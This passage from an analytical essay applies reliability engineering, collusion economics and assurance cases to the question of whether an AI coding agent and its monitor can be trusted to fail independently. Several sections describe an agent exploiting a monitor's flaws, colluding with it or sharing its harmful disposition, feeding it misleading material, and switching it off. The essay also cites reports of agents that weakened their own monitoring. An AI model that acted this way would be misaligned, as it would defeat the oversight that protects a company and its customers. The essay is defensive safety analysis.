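Littlewood and Rushby can multiply the two because the monitor's imperfection "tells us nothing about whether or not A will fail". This is plausible for a reactor protection system, but an agent that has found a flaw in its monitor may start to misbehave because of it. Without that step, all that remains is:

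P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × p_B

The first factor can be anything up to 1, so the bound rises from p_A × p_B towards p_B. With p_B at 1/100:

| How often the agent fails if the monitor has a flaw | Bound |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (the flaw makes no difference) | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Every time | 1 in 100 |

In the bottom row, there is a 99% chance that the monitor is perfect and no harmful change ever gets through, and a 1% chance that it has a flaw the agent can use at will. This doesn't mean that the company should expect one harmful change in every hundred. If the agent used the flaw repeatedly, the company would probably notice and stop it, so the row is pessimistic about the long run, but less so about a harm that needs to happen only once.

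In that row, the agent's good record doesn't count toward the requirement, so the monitor must meet all of it, as in the asymmetric split. To stay within its limit of 1 in 100,000, the company would need a p_B of 1 in 100,000, but the best value Littlewood and Rushby consider credible is 1 in 10,000.

Intent also undermines the same step in reverse, the assumption that a failure of A is no evidence of a flaw in B. Suppose the agent attempts harm once in 1,000 opportunities if the monitor is perfect, but once in 10 if it has a flaw. Before any attempt, the probability of a flaw is 1%. Once the company learns of an attempt, Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating a probability on new evidence) gives:

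(1/100 × 1/10) / (1/100 × 1/10 + 99/100 × 1/1,000) ≈ 50%

So a single attempt should make the company much more suspicious of its monitor.

Littlewood and Rushby see only two ways an assessor's beliefs about the channels could become connected: difficult demands and faults common to both channels. They argue that the first should make no difference, and they cover the second with the probability C. An agent that responds to the monitor's flaws adds a third. The company could try to cover this with C as well, but Littlewood and Rushby did not choose their value of 10⁻⁵ for components that look for each other's weaknesses.

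The bound still holds if the agent can learn nothing about whether its monitor has a flaw. The agent's behaviour then can't depend on the flaw, and the calculation already assumes that a flawed monitor fails whenever the agent does. Secrecy therefore helps more with a possibly perfect monitor than with one that is known to miss things. But p_A must then be the failure rate of an agent that may be trying to do harm, and ordinary testing may not reveal that rate.

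### Exploitation, shared disposition and influence

So far, the agent has only exploited the mistakes of an honest monitor. The two do not cooperate, and the monitor would block the change if it assessed the change correctly, so anything that makes the monitor more accurate on the changes this agent chooses will help.

It is worse if the monitor shares the agent's harmful disposition. In functional safety terms, this is a common cause failure, and the cause may be shared training. Subliminal learning suggests that such a disposition could even pass between models through data that looks harmless. The agent and monitor don't need to communicate, because the same disposition leads the agent to make the harmful change and the monitor to approve it. Making the monitor more accurate would not help, since it already recognises the harm. Such a monitor was never "trusted" in the sense used here,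 but the company may not know that.

Even a small chance of this uses up the company's limit. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that the components share such a disposition, and that the monitor then approves every harmful change the agent makes. If the agent still makes one in 1,000 opportunities, and the original calculation holds in the other 19 cases out of 20, the expected rate is:

1/20 × 1/1,000 + 19/20 × 1/100,000 ≈ 6/100,000

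That is six times the limit, and five-sixths of it comes from the possibility of a shared disposition.

A monitor with good dispositions can also fail because the agent influences it, which is a cascading failure. The agent may influence it through the material it reads, such as a misleading account of what a change does, or through access to the monitor itself. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its agents had weakened their own monitoring during coding work. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

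An agent that can switch off its monitor fails the test of freedom from interference, whether it does so by mistake or on purpose. The company could use a conventional remedy, as with the electric motor's speed check, and run the monitor on separate hardware that the agent can't access. It can't separate the two completely, though, because the monitor has to read the agent's work.

### When does collusion pay?

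Economists have studied a human version of influence, in which an inspector is bribed. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, models an organisation with three levels. A principal wants work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor reports on the agent's effort, which the principal can't observe. The principal corresponds to the company, the agent to the untrusted model, and the supervisor to the trusted monitor.

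In one of Tirole's examples, a worker makes parts, some of which are faulty, and the owner sees only that they have been delivered. An engineer checks a sample and reports the number of faults. Supervision is easy if the owner can observe every payment between the engineer and the worker. The owner bases the worker's pay on the reports and pays the engineer a fixed wage, so the engineer has nothing to gain by lying.

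Hidden payments change the result. If a clean report earns the worker a bonus of $100, say, any bribe of less than $100 leaves both the worker and the engineer better off. In this example, the owner can't get information from the engineer at any price, so the owner wouldn't hire one. Tirole notes that this extreme result isn't general. If the owner can also observe some outcome related to quality, the engineer's pay can depend on it, and supervision may become worthwhile again.

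The bribe usually isn't money, because money is easy to trace. Workers can avoid making trouble for a lenient foreman, and defence contractors can later hire the officials who supervised them. These bargains are not legally enforceable, so they depend mostly on the two parties dealing with each other repeatedly. The worker can also tell better than the owner whether the supervisor has kept a promise, because the worker knows how good the work was. Tirole's evidence comes mainly from case studies and casual observation, including research on French foremen who sided with their workers when reporting to management.

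Tirole discusses several remedies, most of which have some equivalent for AI:

- **Keep relationships short.** Organisations rotate managers and hire consultants. The company could start each review with a fresh copy of the monitor that remembers nothing of earlier ones.
- **Limit what a good report is worth.** Smaller bonuses leave less to share, though they also give the worker less reason to work hard. The company could avoid using the monitor's approval as a reward when training the agent.
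- **Use outside auditors.** This only goes so far, since someone has to check the auditors. Tirole points out that a special police force to check the police doesn't solve everything.
- **Replace judgement with fixed rules.** A foreman may have no power to excuse an absence, even for a good reason that only the foreman knows. The company could require a person to approve every change to its payment system, whatever the monitor concludes.

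Rules have a cost because they waste what the supervisor knows. Tirole suggests that this is one reason why large organisations become bureaucratic.

The company should also be careful about letting its models review each other. If the agent and the monitor each report on the other, they can exchange lenient reviews. This is harder when only the monitor reports, because the agent has little to offer in return.

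*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover both a supervisor who agrees in advance not to look and one who looks and then lies. It finds that the principal can ignore agreements not to look if supervision costs little and is likely to produce information. An AI monitor needs little compute to read a change, so false reports may be the greater concern.

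Tirole's model explains bargains between parties with different interests. A language model has no wage, and it is unclear what would count as a bribe. Tirole's model is also of little help if the two components share a disposition, because they can work toward the same outcome without a bargain for the company to disrupt. In that case, rotating between copies of the same monitor would achieve nothing, but fixed rules would still work, as would an auditor that did not share the disposition.

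### Can diversity prevent collusion?

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that people can get trustworthy answers from untrustworthy AI systems by arranging them so that collusion is a losing strategy, even for a selfish superintelligence. The argument applies to systems that answer questions, including questions about whether another system's answer is deceptive. Drexler set it out in a 2019 report, returned to it in 2022 and restates it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. Some AI safety researchers instead expect sufficiently capable AI systems to collude against people whatever arrangements people make.

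Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite conditions that disrupt it. The last column applies them to the coding agent and its monitor.

| Makes collusion easier | Disrupts collusion | The coding agent and its monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Only two |
| Works even if some refuse | Fails unless all take part | Fails if either refuses |
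| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Depends on the choice of monitor |
| Free communication | Narrow channels | The monitor reads the agent's work, but need not reply |
| Repeated decisions with visible results | Single decisions, little visibility | Many decisions, though the company can erase memories between them |
| Common knowledge of the situation | No shared knowledge of it | Both have probably read about AI monitoring in training |

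According to Drexler, developers have ordinary reasons to create the conditions that disrupt collusion. Several competing systems give better proposals than one, varied critics catch more errors, and a fixed model that treats each problem separately gives more consistent results. Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute the claim.

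The number of participants matters most when any one of them can expose the rest. If each of 20 critics has an independent 10% chance of reporting a deception, the chance that all stay silent is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, compared with 90% for a single critic. But if the 20 critics are copies of one model, they may all report or all stay silent, in which case the chance of silence is again 90%. More participants can even help conspirators if a plot needs only a critical mass, which is why dictators often keep their inner circles small.

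The standard reply to Drexler is that very intelligent systems will find a way to cooperate if they all do better by cooperating. They may not need to exchange messages, because each could predict how the others reason and cooperate with those likely to do the same. Giving them different goals might not prevent this. Suppose two systems each value getting control at 1 and getting shut down at 0. If they collude successfully and then draw lots for control, each can expect 0.5, which is better than nothing. Collusion becomes worthless only if their goals are exactly opposed, so that one system's victory is worth −1 to the other:

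1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0

Critics doubt that current training methods can produce goals so precisely opposed. The example also assumes that collusion succeeds and that otherwise both systems are shut down. A system does better by reporting the other if it can then expect to stay in use and values this at more than 0.5. Drexler's arrangements are meant to create this kind of incentive. He thinks general claims about what clever entities would do are too weak to rule out a whole class of designs.

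The disagreement is mostly about systems far more capable than people, and neither side has experiments that settle it. But even some people who find Drexler persuasive think that preventing collusion takes careful design and many participants, and that two unconstrained systems would become more likely to collude as their capabilities grew. An agent with a single monitor is closer to that two-system case than to Drexler's varied panel of critics.

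The monitor is usually weaker than the agent, which may make collusion harder for a reason Drexler's argument does not rely on. To collude without messages, each must predict the other, and a weak monitor may be unable to do this. But a weaker monitor also makes more unintentional mistakes for the agent to exploit, so the company can't make it as weak as it likes. For deletions, the company can avoid this trade-off by relying on a short program with a list of protected tables. The program has no disposition in common with the agent and cannot gain from a bargain, so the company only has to worry about flaws in the program or its list, and about whether the agent can alter either.

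## What evidence of independence would justify relying on the pair?

A short program with a list of protected tables can stop the agent from deleting records, but the company still needs a monitor that can read code to stop security holes. Before relying on that monitor, the company must identify what it shares with the agent and show that nothing they share is likely to make both fail. Dependent failure analysis serves this purpose in ISO 26262.

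### A dependent failure analysis for the coding agent

Reliability engineers distinguish a root cause, which makes a component fail, from a coupling factor, which exposes several components to the same cause. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of sand in an oil pipe. The sand wears down valves and may disable two similar ones in the same stretch of pipe. Engineers can remove the root cause by filtering out the sand, or weaken the coupling by separating the valves or using different types.

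The company can list the couplings between the model and its monitor, even though nobody can list all the root causes of a language model's mistakes. The table covers the case where the monitor is a language model that looks for security holes.

| Coupling | Failure it could cause | Countermeasure | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both learned the same insecure habit from public code, so the agent writes it and the monitor accepts it | Train the monitor further on security holes from other sources | The monitor's miss rate on holes that this agent introduced |
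| Base model | Both inherit the same blind spot or harmful disposition | Use a different base model, and don't train the monitor on the agent's outputs or those of its teacher | Records of each model's origins, and joint failures on the same cases |
| Developer | The same safety training and tests leave the same gap in both | Buy the monitor from another developer | Training and test records from both developers, and measured joint failures |
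| Safety specification | A type of harm is missing from the rules for both | Have a separate team derive the monitor's rules from the hazards | Test cases from people who have not seen the rules |
| Inputs seen | A misleading comment in the code misleads both | Give the monitor test results and other facts that the agent can't edit | The monitor's verdicts on the same changes with and without misleading material |
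| Shared infrastructure | One outage or wrong setting disables the monitor and lets changes through | Use separate machines and accounts, and hold every change until the monitor approves it | Trials in which engineers switch off the monitor and confirm that changes stop |
| The agent's access to the monitor | The agent alters, disables or influences the monitor | Deny the agent access to the monitor's settings and records, and start each review with a fresh copy | An audit of permissions, and attempts by outside testers to get around them |

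The company can handle infrastructure and access with ordinary engineering, and the trials are cheap and worth doing because simple failures of this kind do happen. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its monitoring system would have caught a serious incident in July more than a day earlier if it had been running. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which a wrong setting in an outside company's test environment gave models access to the internet. If the coding agent's monitor is off for 1% of changes and those changes go live anyway, it uses up the whole miss rate the company allowed by missing about 1% of the harmful changes, even if it makes no mistakes while running.

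Hauge and colleagues describe a similar problem with shared equipment. During a fire, several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly because they all drew hydraulic power from one unit, which probably still had air in its lines after an overhaul. They recommend modelling such a unit as a separate source of failure. The company could likewise add a separate entry to its calculation for the machines and accounts that both models use.

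The couplings that come from training are much harder to rule out. Using a monitor from a different developer is weak evidence of independence, since models from different developers still make many of the same mistakes. Many companies don't have even that separation. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) says it is typical to use one frontier agent to monitor another, and *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. For these couplings, the company needs a measurement of how often the model and the monitor fail together.

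### The beta factor

Engineers face the same difficulty with hardware, and they commonly deal with it by means of a single number. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that also affect the other components in its group. If a component fails at a rate λ, then βλ is the rate of shared failures and (1 − β)λ is the rate of failures that affect it alone. For two similar components that each fail on a demand with probability p, this gives roughly:

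P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The full formulas for hardware also account for testing and repair times, but *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) shows that engineers still add common causes as a separate term.

That term dominates as the components become more reliable. Suppose β is 5%. If each component fails 1 time in 10, common causes account for 36% of joint failures. The share rises to 85% if each fails 1 time in 100, and to 98% at 1 in 1,000. At that last rate, the pair fails about 51 times in a million demands, compared with once if the failures were independent. When failures are this rare, β has almost the same effect as the correlation ρ in the earlier formula.

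The agent and its monitor are not similar components, so the formula needs adapting. Let β be the share of the agent's harmful changes that come from a cause which also blinds the monitor, and suppose that the monitor misses 1 in 100 of the others:

P(harmful change gets through) = 1/1,000 × (β + (1 − β) × 1/100)

The next table puts hardware values of β into this equation. They are only illustrations, since nobody derived them from AI systems.

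| β | Where engineers use this value | Harmful changes that get through, per million opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Nowhere (full independence) | 10 |
| 0.5% | Lowest value in IEC 61508 for control logic | 15 |
| 1% | Lowest value in IEC 61508 for sensors and valves | 20 |
| 5% | Highest value in IEC 61508 for control logic | 60 |
| 10% | Highest value in IEC 61508 for sensors and valves | 109 |
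| 15% | Value from field data for gas and fire detectors | 159 |

The company's limit is 10. With β at 1%, the shared causes alone let 10 harmful changes through, so the monitor would have to catch all the rest.

### How the checklist sets a value

In Part 6 of IEC 61508, IEC (2010) provides guidance on estimating the effect of common cause failures, but only those related to hardware. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, describe its checklist of 37 questions. These cover eight kinds of defence, including physical separation, diversity, simplicity, maintenance procedures, staff training and protection from heat and damp. Typical questions are:

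- Do the signal cables for the two channels run separately everywhere?
- Did different designers, who did not communicate, design the channels?
- Is the system simple, with, for example, no more than 10 inputs or outputs per channel?

Each "yes" earns points, and the number depends partly on whether the system runs diagnostic tests on itself. Engineers add up the points and look up β in a table. Hauge and colleagues explain that β is always between 0.5% and 5% for control logic and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. They find the method insensitive because a single improvement, such as better separation, may not change β.

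Several of these questions would make sense for an AI pair, and it would be easy to add others, such as whether the two models have different base models. It is harder to decide how many points each answer should earn. Govardhan Rao and colleagues had this problem when they tried to add 33 questions to the hardware checklist. They could not work out what a new question should be worth because the standard gives no basis for its scores. They adopted another scoring method, whose ceilings on β also rest on judgement: 10% if the organisation's safety culture is strong, 20% if it is moderate and 30% if it is poor.

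### Could anyone calibrate such a checklist for AI?

Calibrating β requires examining records of real failures. In the oil and gas industry, Hauge and colleagues worked with the staff who ran the equipment at six Norwegian facilities to review about 12,000 maintenance notifications and classify the failures by cause. They found β values of 11% to 20%. The industry's handbook had given 5% to 7%, so calculations based on it had probably been too optimistic about redundant equipment.

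Even these values are rough. Among 346 level transmitters (devices that measure how full a tank is), 54 had unnoticed dangerous faults, and 13 of the 54 occurred in three shared events. The same data give a β of 13%, 18% or 24%, depending on the formula. The facilities also differed greatly, and some equipment had no shared failures at one site and a great many at another.

For AI, this would need similar records from many agents and monitors, showing every harmful action, whether the monitor caught it, and what caused any miss. These records would go out of date quickly, because a developer may replace a model within months, while a type of valve may stay in service for decades. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, the choice of particular models also mattered far more than model family, so a checklist built on general features like family would give many pairs the wrong value.

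Some of the couplings don't fit into a beta factor (β). Hauge and colleagues leave out cascading failures, partly because the available models can't easily accommodate them, so an agent that disables its monitor would need a separate analysis. A β estimated from accidental failures also doesn't apply to an agent that targets its monitor's weaknesses.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, advise engineers not to assume that failures are independent, and to base estimates of correlation on experimental data where possible. This advice is sound, but the data may take a long time to collect. Airbus aircraft have used diverse flight control software for decades, apparently without a critical failure where the software was diverse. Littlewood and Rushby note that such evidence emerges only after years of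 operation and even then is hard to turn into a number. AI monitoring is at a much earlier stage, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many techniques as poorly understood.

So a checklist for AI could help the company find couplings it has overlooked, but any percentage derived from the checklist would be a guess. Hauge and colleagues also recommend using their own checklist to find overlooked couplings.

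### How much testing does each claim need?

Without an accepted value for β, the company has to rely on tests. If a component fails each test with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p, the company needs enough tests to bring this chance down to 5%, which is about 3/p. If the component fails any of them, the company needs more.

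| Claim, with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no failure | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses at most 1 in 100 harmful changes | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| The agent makes a harmful change at most once in 1,000 opportunities | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| The pair lets a harmful change through at most once in 100,000 opportunities | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |

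A monitor's true miss rate has to be much lower than the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. If it misses 1 in 100 harmful changes, it has only a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row. At 1 in 1,000, the chance is 74%. The company must also avoid testing one monitor after another until one passes, because if it tests 20 monitors that each miss 1 in 100, it should expect one to pass by luck.

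Either claim could also be wrong, so with 95% confidence in each, the company can be sure of only 90% confidence that both are true. To get back to 95%, it would need about 370 harmful changes and 3,700 ordinary ones. That is a small increase, but the larger samples provide no evidence that the two rates can be multiplied.

Testing the pair directly avoids that problem, because the result already includes any correlation. But someone has to notice the harmful changes the monitor missed. If a security expert needs ten minutes to check a change, checking 300,000 takes 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work. If experts find only half of the harmful changes, the company must check 600,000 changes and find no harm to support the same claim.

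### Why "representative" is the hard word

The 300 harmful changes support a miss rate of 1 in 100 only if they resemble the harmful changes this agent would make. The company can't collect 300 of those because the agent produces them too rarely, so it has to use substitutes, such as security holes taken from past incidents, planted by its security staff, or written by another model. Past incidents include only the holes someone eventually found. Planted holes reflect what the staff think of, and another model may not make this agent's mistakes.

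The cases also need to differ from one another. Suppose the 300 cases consist of 30 variations on each of 10 holes, and the monitor's verdicts within each group correlate at 0.5. The formula that Kohli used for panels of judges gives each group an effective size of 30/(1 + 29 × 0.5), or about 1.9 separate cases. The whole test is then equivalent to about 19 separate cases, which support only a claim that the monitor misses no more than about 15% of harmful changes.

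A better approach is to test each kind of harmful change separately. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) recommends testing monitors against every threat the safety analysis identifies, because a monitor may detect errors well under one threat and badly under another. With 20 kinds of security hole, the company would need 6,000 cases to support a separate claim about each kind, and about 12,000 to have 95% confidence in all 20 claims at once. The result would hold for any mixture of the 20 kinds, including one the agent chose because the monitor was weakest on it. It would not cover a kind nobody had thought of, or an agent that picked the examples hardest to detect within a kind.

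Every update restarts the count, so a company that updates its agent every three months would never finish the four-month direct test. A new version of the agent may behave differently, so 200,000 harmless changes by the old version are weak evidence about the new one. The monitor's result also lapses, even if the monitor is unchanged, because its coverage can fall when the agent improves. Statistical methods can carry over some confidence from earlier versions as a prior, but the company would have to justify assuming that the new pair is no worse than the old one.

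### Which monitor could be most independent?

The amount of evidence needed also depends on the type of monitor.

| Monitor | What it may share with the agent | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Another language model | Most of its training text, and perhaps its base model or developer | Miss rate on this agent's harmful changes |
| A language model trained on separate data | Training methods, and common habits in the code that people write | The same, with records of where the data came from |
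| A reader of internal activations | The agent's own network, and sometimes its base model | Miss rate on known harmful cases, measured again for each version of the agent |
| A rule-based checker | The safety specification | Proof that the program applies its rules, and a review of the rules |
| A human reviewer | The agent's account of its work, and common misconceptions about code | Miss rate on harmful changes planted among ordinary ones |

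Training the monitor and the agent on separate data would help more if the data didn't overlap. A monitor that starts from a general language model and is then trained on a private collection of security holes still shares most of its training text with the agent. Even fully different training data barely lowered the correlation of safety failures in Chang and colleagues' small models.

A monitor that reads internal activations examines the numbers the agent's network computes while working, rather than what the agent writes, so a misleading explanation need not mislead it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that translates these numbers into ordinary language. When Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases in which the model had recognised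 a test without saying so.

But both parts of the tool start as copies of the model they read, so their base models are as closely coupled as possible. It is unclear how much this matters, because the tool only translates, and a different model or a person could judge the translation. A mistranslation could still hide the harm from that judge. A new version of the agent would also probably need a new tool.

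Interest in these tools has grown because reading a model's text may become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team is concerned that more of a model's reasoning now happens without appearing in its written output. Anthropic already uses monitors based on the team's tools in production, but the team says in the same December statement that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Henry quotes a similar assessment from Google DeepMind's interpretability team a year earlier, that most existing techniques struggle with large models on long, complex tasks. The coding company could therefore add one of these tools to its other checks, but should not rely on it to meet the main requirement.

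A human reviewer shares no training run with the agent, but the agent learned to program from what people wrote, so the two may share misconceptions. Staying attentive is a more practical problem. If 1 change in 1,000 is harmful and each review takes ten minutes, a reviewer sees a harmful change about once every 167 hours of work. At 100 changes an hour, the company would also need about 17 people reviewing at any time. It makes more sense to reserve human review for the few changes that could do the most damage.

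Only the rule-based checker could support a claim that doesn't depend on the agent. Littlewood and Rushby list the evidence needed for such a claim: assessors' confidence that a formal specification captures the critical properties, a proof that the software meets that specification, and tests without failures. The company can't write such a specification for security holes in general.

### Recording the argument in an assurance case

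An assurance case sets out why people should believe that a system is safe enough. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), whose *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* includes one for safety monitors, build it from claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. They also record "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. Their template has a component that uses machine learning, guards that detect when it leaves its permitted range, and a recovery action. Applied to the coding agent, it might look like this:

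| Part of the case | Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | This version of the agent makes at most 1 harmful change in 1,000 opportunities | 3,000 representative changes, none harmful | Reviewers overlooked some harmful changes |
| Guard | This version of the monitor misses at most 1 in 100 of them | 300 representative harmful changes, none missed | The test changes differ from the agent's own |
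| Recovery action | Blocking a change leaves the software safe | Trials that interrupt the agent at every stage of its work | The agent is halfway through moving a database |
| Side claim | The company may multiply the two rates | Dependent failure analysis and measured joint failures | A coupling that nobody has closed |

A side claim explains why the other claims are enough to support the conclusion. Bloomfield and colleagues consider the structure of their template unremarkable and think the important reasoning is in its side claim. In the coding example, the first three rows could all be true and far too many harmful changes could still reach customers, because only the side claim addresses independence.

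Their list of defeaters includes a guard that is not diverse enough. They suggest giving it different input data, running it on a separate computer, or justifying some dependence and accounting for it. The last option is the most realistic for two language models. The company could replace its side claim with a weaker one, that no more than 5% of the agent's harmful changes come from causes that also make the monitor miss them. It would then have to weaken its overall claim from 1 to 6 harmful changes per 100,000 opportunities.

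The template excludes threats from an adversary, which is reasonable for a camera that recognises traffic lights but leaves a gap for an untrusted model. The company would need a further side claim that the agent's harmful changes don't depend on what the monitor tends to miss. The dependent failure analysis can support this claim by showing that the agent has had little chance to learn about its monitor, but ordinary test results can't establish it.

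Keeping claims narrow also helps. One claim that Bloomfield and colleagues consider plausible for current technology is that a system correctly identifies 95% of the traffic lights in the city of Vitoria, with 60% confidence. The company's claim should similarly name the versions of both models, the type of work and the level of confidence, so that everyone can see when it no longer applies.

### What a claim limit would mean for the company

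Assessors sometimes set a claim limit, which is the strongest figure they will accept for a type of system however good the evidence looks. One example is the 10⁻⁵ that Littlewood and Rushby set aside for common causes. Applied to the coding agent, that figure would equal the company's entire limit of 1 in 100,000, leaving no allowance for independent mistakes by either model.

For two language models, an assessor could instead set a lower limit on β, such as 10%. The assessor would then credit the monitor with reducing harm by a factor of about nine, whatever its test results. To stay within 1 in 100,000, the company would need an agent that makes at most one harmful change in about 11,000 opportunities. Showing this would take about 33,000 changes in a row without a harmful one, far more than 3,000 but only a ninth as many as the direct test requires.

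The company gets this saving only if the 10% comes from experience with other pairs. To establish the figure from this agent's own behaviour, the company would need to see the monitor catch about 30 of the agent's harmful changes and miss none. An agent that makes one harmful change per 11,000 opportunities would take more than 300,000 opportunities to produce that many, so the company would save nothing over the direct test. If the true figure was 50% rather than the assessor's 10%, about 46 harmful changes per million opportunities would get through instead of 10.

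The company could also set a looser limit for the pair. If people review every change to the login and payment code, a security hole elsewhere may do much less damage, and the company might accept 1 harmful change in 10,000 opportunities for the rest of the code. With β at 10%, the original agent, which makes 1 harmful change in 1,000 opportunities, would very nearly meet that limit.
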